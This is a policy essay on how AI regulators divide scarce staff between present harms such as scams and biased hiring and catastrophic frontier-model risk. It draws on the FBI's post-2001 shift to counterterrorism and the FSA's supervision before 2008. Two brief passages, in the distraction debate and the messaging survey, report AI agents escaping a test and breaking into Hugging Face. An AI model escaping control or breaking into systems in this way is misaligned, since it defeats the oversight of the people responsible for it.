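James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, on 17 November 2026. It will focus on privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The laws it can use include a requirement that chatbots make reasonable efforts to recognise and respond to suicidal users, and bans on the harmful distribution of intimate images, including deepfakes. From June 2027 the unit will also be able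 to act against unsafe chatbot features for children.

ASSET will also lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. DIGIT receives the registrations and reports and can fine developers for certain disclosure and payment failures. The attorney general can sue a large developer for not submitting a required report, or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its own safety framework. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so the company would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit.

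This arrangement lets DIGIT's few staff keep reading reports while lawyers elsewhere litigate the cases. But DIGIT depends on those lawyers to take its referrals seriously, and they will have plenty of other work. Scam victims will keep asking for help recovering their money, while a misleading sentence in a developer's safety framework has no victims unless the danger it hides becomes real. Cristy Phillips, the lawyer who will lead ASSET, will therefore have to divide her team between present harms and catastrophic risk. She can also move people between the two as cases come in, which the heads of the city department and DIGIT can't do.

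*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the unit, ASSET, was still hiring staff in mid-November and will sit in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, where it will help other bureaus with technical investigations. Hiring bias isn't among its announced priorities, but the attorney general has a separate Civil Rights Bureau that can bring discrimination cases. ASSET may help most on bias by lending that bureau someone who can examine a hiring tool's records.

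Federal opposition to state AI laws may also take up some of James's staff time. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. If it sues over the RAISE Act, James's office will have to defend the Act as well as enforce it. James has joined other attorneys general from both parties in opposing federal legislation that would restrict state AI rules.

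### Regulating only the largest developers

The revenue threshold makes DIGIT's job feasible with a small staff. It also shares the burden fairly, because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford a safety team. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up that has raised billions from investors could train a very capable model before it sells anything. It would have to report critical incidents but not send DIGIT quarterly assessments, so DIGIT would probably know little about its work until something went wrong.

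The amended Act therefore leaves out some developers that the original might have covered, since a start-up could well spend $100 million on computing. Legislators could have covered any frontier developer that met either the original test or the amended one. That would have added a few firms to DIGIT's list and perhaps a few weeks of reading to its workload.

A short list of companies to check is harder to draw up for biased hiring, because thousands of employers use hiring tools. Local Law 144 puts its duties on those employers, although many of them buy software from the same vendors. If the law made each vendor audit its product across all its customers, the city department could start with a few dozen companies instead of searching every large employer's website. The department would still have to examine employers that customise a tool or train it on their own past hiring, since the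 same product can be biased at one company but not at another.

### Relying on outside auditors

Outside audits let a regulator rely on staff it doesn't employ. Illinois will require them for catastrophic risk starting in 2028 under SB 315, a July 2026 law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. New York has no such requirement, but it does make large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. In September 2026 California governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system of independent safety audits.

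Local Law 144 already relies on private auditors for a simpler task, calculating a few ratios. Even so, the Comptroller found faults in the auditors' independence and methods that the city department had missed. Companies choose and pay the auditors, as they will under the federal accord, so a regulator needs enough expertise to notice a bad audit.

Even a correct calculation can hide bias if the data are incomplete. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The audit excluded another 20 applicants who left the question about their sex blank. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women is 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.70. A regulator who only checks whether the published ratio is above 0.80 would miss this difference.

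An audit can also measure the wrong stage of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* examined Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper argues that an audit of the kind Local Law 144 requires would have found no discrimination. When it looked at each stage separately, the paper found that women were shortlisted at only 0.76 times the rate of men for full-time jobs and 0.79 times for jobs with middling salaries. Women also earned less than men in 15 of 20 sectors. A law that specifies one overall figure gives the regulator little basis for demanding these more detailed ones.

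Auditors of frontier developers will have a harder job because they have no standard calculation like the impact ratio. They can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Illinois will also need its own specialists to repeat some of the tests, as the federal government would under its accord.

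## Does talk of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

The New York attorney general's new unit will have one team handle both scams and frontier models, and many researchers who study present harms would expect the scams to get less attention. They argue that talk of AI killing huge numbers of people draws attention and money away from people AI is already harming. This argument spread in 2023, when leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the dispute has been about extinction, but the argument could apply equally to the smaller catastrophes that California's law covers.

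### The critics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru told a human rights conference in June 2023 that talk of extinction was a diversion. She said it came from people who were investing heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). That year, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works with Gebru, published a Scientific American article titled "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". Their examples of real harm included wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

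The editors of Nature wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They thought such narratives encouraged countries to race to build AI and let a few technology executives dominate the discussion of rules. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in 2025 that "the real danger is not in the future; it is in the present". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes her with approval and adds that no AI system had yet strategically worked against its makers' intentions, but seven months later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

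Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that one alarming topic can dominate because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, made the charge most relevant to regulators, writing that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

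Some legislators agree. The House of Lords committee that found the British government's view of AI safety too narrow also called fears for human existence exaggerated. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee said these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

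### The replies

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, break the distraction argument into steps and reject most of them. They say a critic must first show that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as attracting investment to AI, giving executives control of the policy debate or turning legislators towards future systems, and then show that those effects detract from work on present harms. They think ChatGPT's success explains the investment boom better than fear does. They also note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down.

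Their evidence on legislators comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is out of date, because he signed a bill on catastrophic risk, SB 53, a year later. Within weeks he also signed a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for children, so acting on catastrophic risk did not stop California from legislating on a present harm.

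Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 forum analysis by Grunewald, who found that searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown while extinction was in the news, and that organisations working on present harms were still winning grants. Grunewald was writing within a year of the first big headlines, when few funders would have had time to change their plans. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has since said he was wrong to make the distraction argument. He thinks campaigners on present harms and those on catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work, despite being reluctant to cooperate.

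Other researchers question whether the two concerns compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a later catastrophe more likely. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) opposes any sharp boundary between research on catastrophic harms and research on other harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the two kinds of harm share remedies. In their example, public anger over teenagers who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help prevent a catastrophe. They warn that legislators might settle for shallower measures, such as age limits.

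A legislature can require tests for both near-term and catastrophic harms in a single sentence, but an agency will probably need different specialists to interpret the results. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some remedies compete, since cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Whistleblower protection can more easily address both, because one portal can take reports about either kind of harm.

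### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research:

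- 3,000 Americans in February 2024
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024
- 4,800 Americans in June 2024

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, recording their 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

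Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on whether AI could cause each outcome (capability), how likely it was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
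|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
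| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Of the seven ratings of immediate harm, six went up and one went down, and only one of the increases is statistically clear. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The p-values are adjusted for the number of things tested.

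The fall of 0.42 in May is the study's best evidence for distraction, since it only just misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June estimate and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply that the true effect on impact probably lies between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so any distraction among those Americans was small. The June experiment had no British participants, though, so it can't rule out a larger effect in Britain.

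Whichever headlines they had read, participants in June rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the two about equal in impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

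These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias. They matter most to regulators that depend on complaints, such as Britain's ICO, because people who stopped worrying about their data would presumably complain less. But the experiments showed people only five headlines, and even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. The experiments therefore measured the effect of slightly more such news and could not measure the effect of the earlier coverage.

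On a rating scale, participants can also report more concern about every harm at once, but the British Treasury can't spend the same £415 million on both biosecurity and discrimination cases. If headlines about extinction raised a minister's concern about catastrophe by a quarter of a point and left her concern about bias unchanged, she might still move money from bias to catastrophe.

### What moves people to act

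On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages on the risks of AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person had to pick the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

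Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Catastrophic risk laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover AI-assisted weapons, so the public may care more about these laws than the score for existential risk suggests.

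The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups and want the public to press for rules that would also prevent catastrophe, so they had a reason to find out which messages work. Their result was unwelcome to campaigners who talk about extinction. However, three messages per theme is a small sample, and one mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. The survey also took place before the break-ins of summer 2026, which gave people a concrete example of AI systems escaping control.

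Public pressure of this kind would not necessarily help the regulators of present harms. None of the offices in Brussels, London, Washington or New York is responsible for preventing AI from replacing workers. Several of them, including the FTC and Ofcom, are responsible for children's safety, which is likely to get more of their attention. Biased hiring tools draw less public concern than job loss or children's safety, and work on them could lose staff to a popular near-term harm as easily as to a catastrophic one.

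### Legislators' and newspapers' agendas

Studies of official documents measure government attention more directly. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of 18 AI committees set up by US states. Eleven of the 18 mention discrimination or toxic content, and eight mention false or misleading information. About three mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None mentions an AI pursuing goals of its own, a risk discussed in 48% of the research papers used for comparison. The counts include even brief mentions.

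Up to 2025, then, talk of catastrophe had hardly reached these committees, let alone displaced their concern about bias. The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and 11 of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a motive. Enthusiasm for the industry probably drew more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction did, as it had at NIST. But the reports were a poor guide to later laws, since California and Illinois, which both had committees in the study, went on to pass laws on frontier models.

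News coverage shows a similar pattern. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected about 31,000 freely available articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to sort the risks in them. Social, economic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall, although right-leaning American outlets wrote more about malicious use. The period includes 2023, when warnings of extinction were most prominent.

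The US Congress has become more worried about catastrophe since 2024. The Senate's road map for AI laws that year and its supporting material mentioned existential risk only once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). By September 2026, autonomous cyberattacks were driving Congress's interest in AI, according to the title of IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Present harms remain on the agenda. At a House subcommittee's discussion in April 2026, members raised leaks of government data and sexual deepfakes as well as fears of destruction, according to Rep. Min's office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Senator Ed Markey has put ten of his bills into a package that covers algorithmic bias and children's privacy, The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots*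 reports. But introducing a bill takes little of a senator's time, and most bills never become law.

Counting topics in reports, articles or bills can't show what an agency's staff would have worked on if nobody had warned of catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi weakened the case that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals, but leaves open whether it affects institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Answering that question would take records of how one agency's staff spent their time before and after its leaders became alarmed. The EU's AI Office and its counterparts are too new to have many such records, but the FBI has them for the years around September 11, 2001.

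## The FBI after September 11, 2001

The FBI is the US Justice Department's main investigative agency rather than a regulator, but it has too few agents to pursue every offence under the more than 200 federal laws it enforces. In 2002 it began moving many agents from common crimes to preventing terrorism. Agents in its field offices record what share of their time they spend on each type of case, so auditors can compare what the FBI planned with what its agents did. The fullest account is *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), by the Office of the Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. It mostly compares fiscal year 2000 with fiscal year 2004, because the investigation of the September 11 attacks distorted the records in between.

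Before the attacks, the FBI officially ranked terrorism in its top tier of priorities, but most agents worked on drugs, fraud and violent crime. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden's followers might be training at American flight schools. Headquarters had not acted on the warning by 11 September, when the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Shortly afterwards the director told field offices that "the FBI has just one set of priorities: Stop the next attack", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Terrorism Investigations*. In 2002 he issued a list of ten priorities with terrorism first. White-collar crime, which includes most fraud, came seventh and violent crime eighth, according to *FBI Transformation* (2004) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

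### The plan and the time records

The FBI had funding for 10,474 field agents in 2000 and only 10,911 in 2005, so most of the extra people it assigned to counterterrorism had to come from other work. That work shrank, according to the Inspector General's figures.

| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents funded for traditional crime | 6,896 | 5,753 | −17% |
| Agents working on traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |
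| Criminal cases opened | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |
| Criminal matters sent to federal prosecutors | 22,876 | 16,725 | −27% |
| Agents on bank fraud under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |
| Agents on bank fraud of $100,000 or more | 287 | 243 | −15% |

The FBI planned to take 1,143 posts from traditional crime, most of them from drugs and organised crime. But in 2004 it had 1,279 fewer agents working on traditional crime than the reduced plan allowed, compared with a shortfall of 232 in 2000. The plan would have cut the number of agents working on traditional crime by about a sixth, but the number actually fell by a third.

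The main reason was an instruction to field offices that no terrorism matter could go unaddressed. Managers told the auditors that they would not tolerate an understaffed terrorism squad, so they left every vacancy in the office on the criminal squads. If headquarters borrowed a terrorism agent for a few months, a criminal agent normally filled in, but nobody replaced a criminal agent who went away. Terrorism squads also had priority for the surveillance teams, so criminal agents had to do their own time-consuming surveillance.

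An earlier audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization*, found that in 2003 the FBI used 845 more agents on terrorism than it had funded and 879 fewer on everything else. The two numbers nearly match, as you would expect if terrorism squads filled their shortages with agents from other squads.

### What a rule of never waiting does

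Suppose a field office has 100 agents and budgets 30 of them for terrorism. In a quiet month, terrorism leads need only those 30, and the other 70 work on everything else. If a run of tips then needs 45 agents, the criminal squads drop to 55. The office doesn't control how many tips come in, so fraud cases can lose agents without anyone there deciding that fraud matters less that month.

The FBI's rule also put the weakest terrorism lead ahead of the strongest case of any other kind, so managers could not weigh what each additional agent would achieve. The first few people on a terrorism squad presumably take the most worrying leads. The sixtieth may spend a week on a tip that a neighbour phoned in out of spite, while a fraud case with a named suspect and bank records waits. To prevent the most harm, managers would stop moving agents to terrorism once the next agent could prevent more harm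 in their current job.

Even the FBI's other priorities received less attention. Public corruption was its top criminal priority, yet it had fewer agents in 2004 than in 2000, and the number recovered only after the FBI reviewed its field offices' work. An account that Congress created in 1996 to reimburse the FBI for health care fraud work paid for 420 agents in 2004, but only 377 worked on it. New York's DIGIT office will also have earmarked income, from fees on AI developers, and the FBI's experience suggests that someone should check how its staff spend their time as well as how much money it gets.

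The headcount probably understates the loss. Officials at six federal prosecutors' offices commented on the experience of the agents still handling traditional crime, and some said the FBI had moved its seasoned white-collar investigators to terrorism. Investigating complex fraud takes years of practice, so the newer agents who inherited these cases made slower progress.

There were good reasons for the rule that every tip be followed up. In early 2002 nobody could tell which tip was the next Phoenix warning, and a manager who ranks leads will sometimes rank the crucial one too low. The rule is also easy to understand and hard to evade. It makes most sense in the first months after an attack, when a second one may be under way. The FBI was still applying it in 2004, although by then it had had more than two years to learn which sorts of tip came to nothing.

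### What the FBI stopped investigating

The number of criminal cases fell faster than the number of agents working on them, because headquarters told field offices to concentrate on the most significant cases. For every 100 criminal cases it opened, the FBI referred about 36 matters to prosecutors in 2000 and about 49 in 2004. Agents seem to have dropped their weaker cases first, as good triage requires. The actual improvement may be smaller, since some of the matters referred in 2004 came from cases opened years earlier.

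In August 2002, the FBI raised the minimum loss that would justify a financial crime investigation. The seven field offices that the auditors visited opened 490 cases of bank fraud under $100,000 in 2000 and 44 in 2004, and Chicago went from 114 to one. An agent with time for one case will usually prevent more loss by investigating a $2 million fraud than a $50,000 one. But forty $50,000 frauds also cost $2 million, and if nobody investigates any of them, the people who commit them can continue.

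Criminals can also learn where the threshold is. The chief federal prosecutor for one district told GAO that people in the area seemed to know the new limits and were passing counterfeit cheques for amounts just below them. The British privacy regulator's published criteria for archiving complaints carry a similar risk, because a company can work out that it will probably escape attention if each of its breaches affects only a few adults.

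The FBI cut its telemarketing fraud work almost as deeply, from 60 agents to 16. The Phoenix office disbanded its telemarketing fraud task force, though an FBI official there called such fraud a significant problem in Arizona. The US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes that use the mail, tried to do more but didn't have enough staff.

### Who took over the work

Other agencies made up for the FBI's reduced work best on crimes they already specialised in. Before the attacks, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had about twice as many agents working on drugs as the FBI. From 2001 to 2003, the FBI sent 39% fewer drug matters to prosecutors, but the total from all federal agencies fell by only 2%, according to GAO. The ATF, the federal firearms agency, sent so many more violent crime cases that the total from all agencies rose by 29%.

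No other agency covered white-collar crime as broadly as the FBI. Over the same two years, the FBI sent prosecutors 1,610 fewer white-collar matters, while all other agencies together sent 875 more, making up just over half of the decline. They made up none of the decline in bank fraud matters. According to the Inspector General's data, federal agencies sent prosecutors 1,701 fewer bank fraud matters in 2004 than in 2000, and the FBI accounted for 1,700 of that drop.

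State and local police were the other possible replacement. The auditors surveyed 3,514 police agencies in 12 of the FBI's 56 field office areas, and 1,265 replied. Most reported no effect on their work. 9% said the FBI's shift had harmed their white-collar investigations, and 11% said it had helped. At least 64% hadn't noticed any change in how hard the FBI worked on any category of crime.

The auditors then interviewed officials at 47 departments in seven cities, who gave a different account. Caseloads had grown, and officials said they lacked the money, the expertise and sometimes the legal authority to investigate bank fraud that crossed state lines. Many believed that nobody was investigating these crimes. One official in South Florida had stopped asking the FBI for help because it kept turning him down.

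The choice of departments explains part of the contrast. The auditors interviewed the main police force in each city and picked others because they had reported an effect, good or bad. The survey went to nearly every police agency in the 12 areas, many of which would seldom see a complicated fraud. The wording also matters, because the survey asked whether the FBI's shift had affected the agency's own operations. If a bank used to report a $60,000 fraud to the FBI and now reports it to nobody, the local police have no extra work and can truthfully say nothing has changed. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that most police forces coped, but poor evidence that anyone investigated the crimes.

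The federal government also cut funds that might have helped the police take over. Justice Department aid to state and local law enforcement fell from $2.9 billion in fiscal year 2001 to $1 billion in 2008, according to GAO's *Balancing Fighting Crime versus Terrorism*.

### Did fraud increase?

Fewer investigations need not mean more crime. Trung Nguyen, an accounting researcher, looked for an effect on crime itself by comparing FBI field offices with one another. Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement*, used a method called difference-in-differences, which works as follows:

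1. Find an event that changed enforcement for reasons unrelated to local fraud. The attacks of September 11 qualify, since the FBI didn't move its agents because fraud had fallen.
2. Find places where the event changed enforcement by different amounts. Nguyen used the size of the local Muslim population to capture how strongly the change hit each area.
3. Compare the change in white-collar cases between the offices that shifted more and those that shifted less.
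4. Make the same comparison for the amount of white-collar crime in the areas those offices cover.

Suppose recorded fraud rises from 100 to 130 in an area where the FBI reassigned many agents, and from 100 to 110 in an area where it reassigned few. The rise of 10 in the second area is an estimate of how much fraud would have risen anyway, because of the economy or new technology. The method therefore attributes the other 20 frauds in the first area to the loss of agents.

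An area's Muslim population can serve as a measure of where the FBI looked for terrorists after the attacks, because the bureau concentrated on Muslim communities. Newspapers reported in January 2003 that headquarters had told field offices to count the mosques in their areas. The measure is not evidence of where any terrorists were.

Nguyen found that offices that moved more of their attention from white-collar crime to terrorism cut the number of white-collar cases they sent to prosecutors significantly more than other offices. In the areas they covered, wire fraud (fraud committed by phone, internet or other electronic communication), illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions all increased more than elsewhere. The results for bank and wire fraud fit what the auditors heard in interviews. The increase in insider trading is more surprising, because corporate fraud was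 the FBI's top financial priority and gained agents nationally, but many of those agents were probably working on accounting scandals such as Enron.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Without the shift, fraud would have followed the same path in both kinds of area. Many American Muslims live around big cities such as New York, Chicago and Detroit, and fraud there might have grown faster anyway, for example because house prices rose faster.
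- The size of the Muslim population affects white-collar crime only through the FBI's decisions.
- The measure of crime doesn't depend on the FBI's own cases, which would fall as agents left even if fraud was rising.
- Fraudsters didn't simply move. If ten of them left a well-policed area for a neglected one, the gap between the two would grow by twenty with no increase in the total.

The link between Muslim population and staffing was loose. New York has one of the country's largest Muslim populations, yet its FBI office had 120 agents on financial crime in 2000 and 125 in 2004, while the number in Phoenix halved. Nguyen's method needs the link to hold only on average, but exceptions like New York make the estimates less precise. The study is still much better evidence than a national before-and-after comparison, because it excludes anything that affected the whole country equally.

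### Was the shift a mistake?

GAO concluded in 2004 that the data were inconclusive about how the FBI's shift to counterterrorism had affected federal efforts against drugs, white-collar crime and violent crime. It had less than three years of figures, and prosecutors were still receiving cases that had begun before the attacks. It also couldn't know which cases the FBI would have pursued with more agents. Its caution was reasonable for drugs and violent crime, where other agencies did much of the enforcement. For fraud, the Inspector General's extra year of data and Nguyen's comparison have since considerably weakened the case for that caution.

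The legal scholar Nicholas Ryder goes much further, arguing that the war on terrorism had a "catastrophic impact" on the FBI's ability to tackle the mortgage fraud associated with the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. If he is right, neglecting many small crimes contributed to a disaster, much as Kasirzadeh's accumulative view of AI risk would predict. But careless lending and banks with too little capital also caused the crisis, so a few hundred more investigators would probably have reduced the losses but not prevented the crisis.

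The benefits of the shift are even harder to measure than its drawbacks. The number of terrorism matters that the FBI sent to prosecutors rose from 150 in 2000 to 1,198 in 2004, but these referrals don't measure how many attacks were prevented. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects federal enforcement records, points out that much of the FBI's terrorism work never leads to a criminal case. No statistics count the plotters who gave up because agents visited them, or the harmless people whom agents also visited.

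A rough calculation can still show how much the shift had to achieve. If an agent costs $200,000 a year, the 2,190 agents who left traditional crime cost about $440 million a year. At $6 million a life, close to the Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time, an attack that kills 3,000 people does $18 billion of harm, not counting damage to buildings. The shift would be worth its cost if it lowered the annual chance of such an attack by about 2.5 percentage points. If the agents' former work had been preventing harm worth twice what they cost, the reduction would have to be about 5 points. Someone who thought another attack was likely in 2002 could easily believe that the FBI achieved this.

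But the sum covers the whole move, and the 1,279 agents beyond the plan need a separate justification. Most of the benefit presumably came from the planned transfer. The extra agents followed up tips as they came in, and no one else took up the investigations they left. It is quite possible that the FBI was right to move a thousand agents but should not have moved the next thousand.

### How an AI office differs

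The FBI could move people quickly because fraud investigators already knew how to interview witnesses and trace money. Complaints staff can't take over model testing as easily, so an alarm about a frontier model would draw few people from an AI regulator's complaints team in the first month. Over several years, it could still divert the director's time, the next round of hiring and the budget from complaints.

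Most of the AI agencies in Europe and the United States also handle only part of the problem. The EU's AI Office handles few bias cases, and the UK's AI Security Institute handles none. The New York attorney general's ASSET unit is much more like the FBI, since it covers both scams and frontier developers and its lawyers can work on either. If a developer made a false safety statement before a disaster, the attorney general would suffer far more for missing it than for neglecting many scams, so she has a reason to tell the unit to put every frontier matter first.

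A regulator of frontier AI can predict its workload better than the FBI could, because most of its information comes from a few developers, whereas anyone could phone the FBI with a tip. This advantage would shrink if AI agents started causing incidents every week, or if the public sent in large numbers of reports. AI regulators also have fewer capable agencies around them to take over work they drop. The DEA might take a drug case that the FBI dropped, but most EU countries were late to name their contact points for the AI Act, and the EEOC has dropped cases of unintentional bias. Present AI harms that a regulator abandons are therefore more likely to go unaddressed, as small bank frauds did when the FBI dropped them.

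Agencies can also shift staff between priorities without a catastrophe. In May 2025 Reuters, citing four anonymous sources, reported that field offices had told FBI agents to spend about a third of their time on illegal immigration and to give white-collar cases a lower priority for the rest of the year. Security Management's *FBI to Spend Less Time on White Collar Crime* notes that the number of offices involved was unknown. TRAC (2025) found that white-collar prosecutions had already fallen by more than 10% from the previous fiscal year and expected the guidance to deepen the decline. An AI agency could likewise reassign its bias investigators to whichever harm its government cares about most that year.

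Britain's ICO also has work it can't put off, since it must consider every complaint. But the duty stops at a first look, so managers can work out in advance how many people it will take. An AI office could make a similar promise about catastrophic risk. A technical specialist would read every serious incident report within a day, and any case that needed more work would then compete with bias and privacy cases for staff. The promise would need an exception for an attack in progress. The office would do well to settle these terms early, because few politicians would vote for any limit in the weeks after a disaster.

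## The UK Financial Services Authority before the 2008 crisis

While the FBI was neglecting everyday fraud to prevent a rare disaster, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was working hard on how banks treated their customers and paying little attention to whether a large bank might collapse. In October 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) could no longer borrow enough to keep going, and the government put £45.5 billion into it. The government sold its last shares in 2025, having lost about £10 billion, and the recession that came with the banking crisis cost the country far more.

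The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) is the fullest account of how officials supervised the bank. The agency wrote it after a public outcry over its decision to bring no charges for the collapse, so it had an interest in sharing the blame. But it let two outside advisers check the draft, and much of the criticism is of the FSA's own senior managers.

### Two jobs for the same supervisors

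Financial regulators check whether firms treat their customers fairly (conduct supervision) and whether they are sound enough to survive losses (prudential supervision). A bank's soundness depends mainly on its capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) and its liquidity (the cash it can raise quickly if lenders want their money back). A pensioner who has bought an unsuitable investment may complain, but customers of a bank with too little capital notice nothing until it is about to fail.

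The FSA supervised both the soundness and the sales practices of the largest banks and about 25,000 financial intermediaries. Each big bank had a single team of supervisors for both, and sometimes one person handled both. Parliament had given the agency four objectives: confidence in the financial system, public understanding of finance, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. Parliament added financial stability only in 2010.

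The FSA had good reason to worry about how firms treated their customers. Firms had sold unsuitable pensions and mortgage investments on a large scale, and in late 2003 the agency launched an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly. Firms had to show, with internal documents and real examples, that they looked after customers at every stage from product design to after-sales service, and supervisors had to read the documents and visit the firms. Banks later paid more than £38 billion in compensation over payment protection insurance, which they had sold to many people who didn't need it or couldn't claim on it. The compensation was several times what the state lost on its RBS shares.

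### Impact multiplied by probability

The FSA was well known for its risk-based regulation. In 2007 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found that other regulators increasingly saw its approach as a model. The system worked as follows:

1. Supervisors estimated a firm's impact, meaning the harm its problems could do, mainly from figures in the returns the firm sent them.
2. They estimated the probability of trouble from the riskiness of the business, then allowed for the quality of its managers, controls, capital and liquidity.
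3. They multiplied impact by probability to get the size of the risk, which determined how closely they watched the firm.
4. They sent the firm's board a letter about the risks, with a programme of actions to reduce them.

RBS always had a high impact score, so only a high estimate of its probability of failure could have alerted supervisors. Suppose a bank's collapse would do £50 billion of harm. If the chance of collapse is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is £50 million a year. If it is 1 in 50, the expected harm is £1 billion a year. Ten years without a collapse would do little to show which estimate is right, because a bank with a 1-in-50 annual chance of collapse would still survive that long about 82% of the time.

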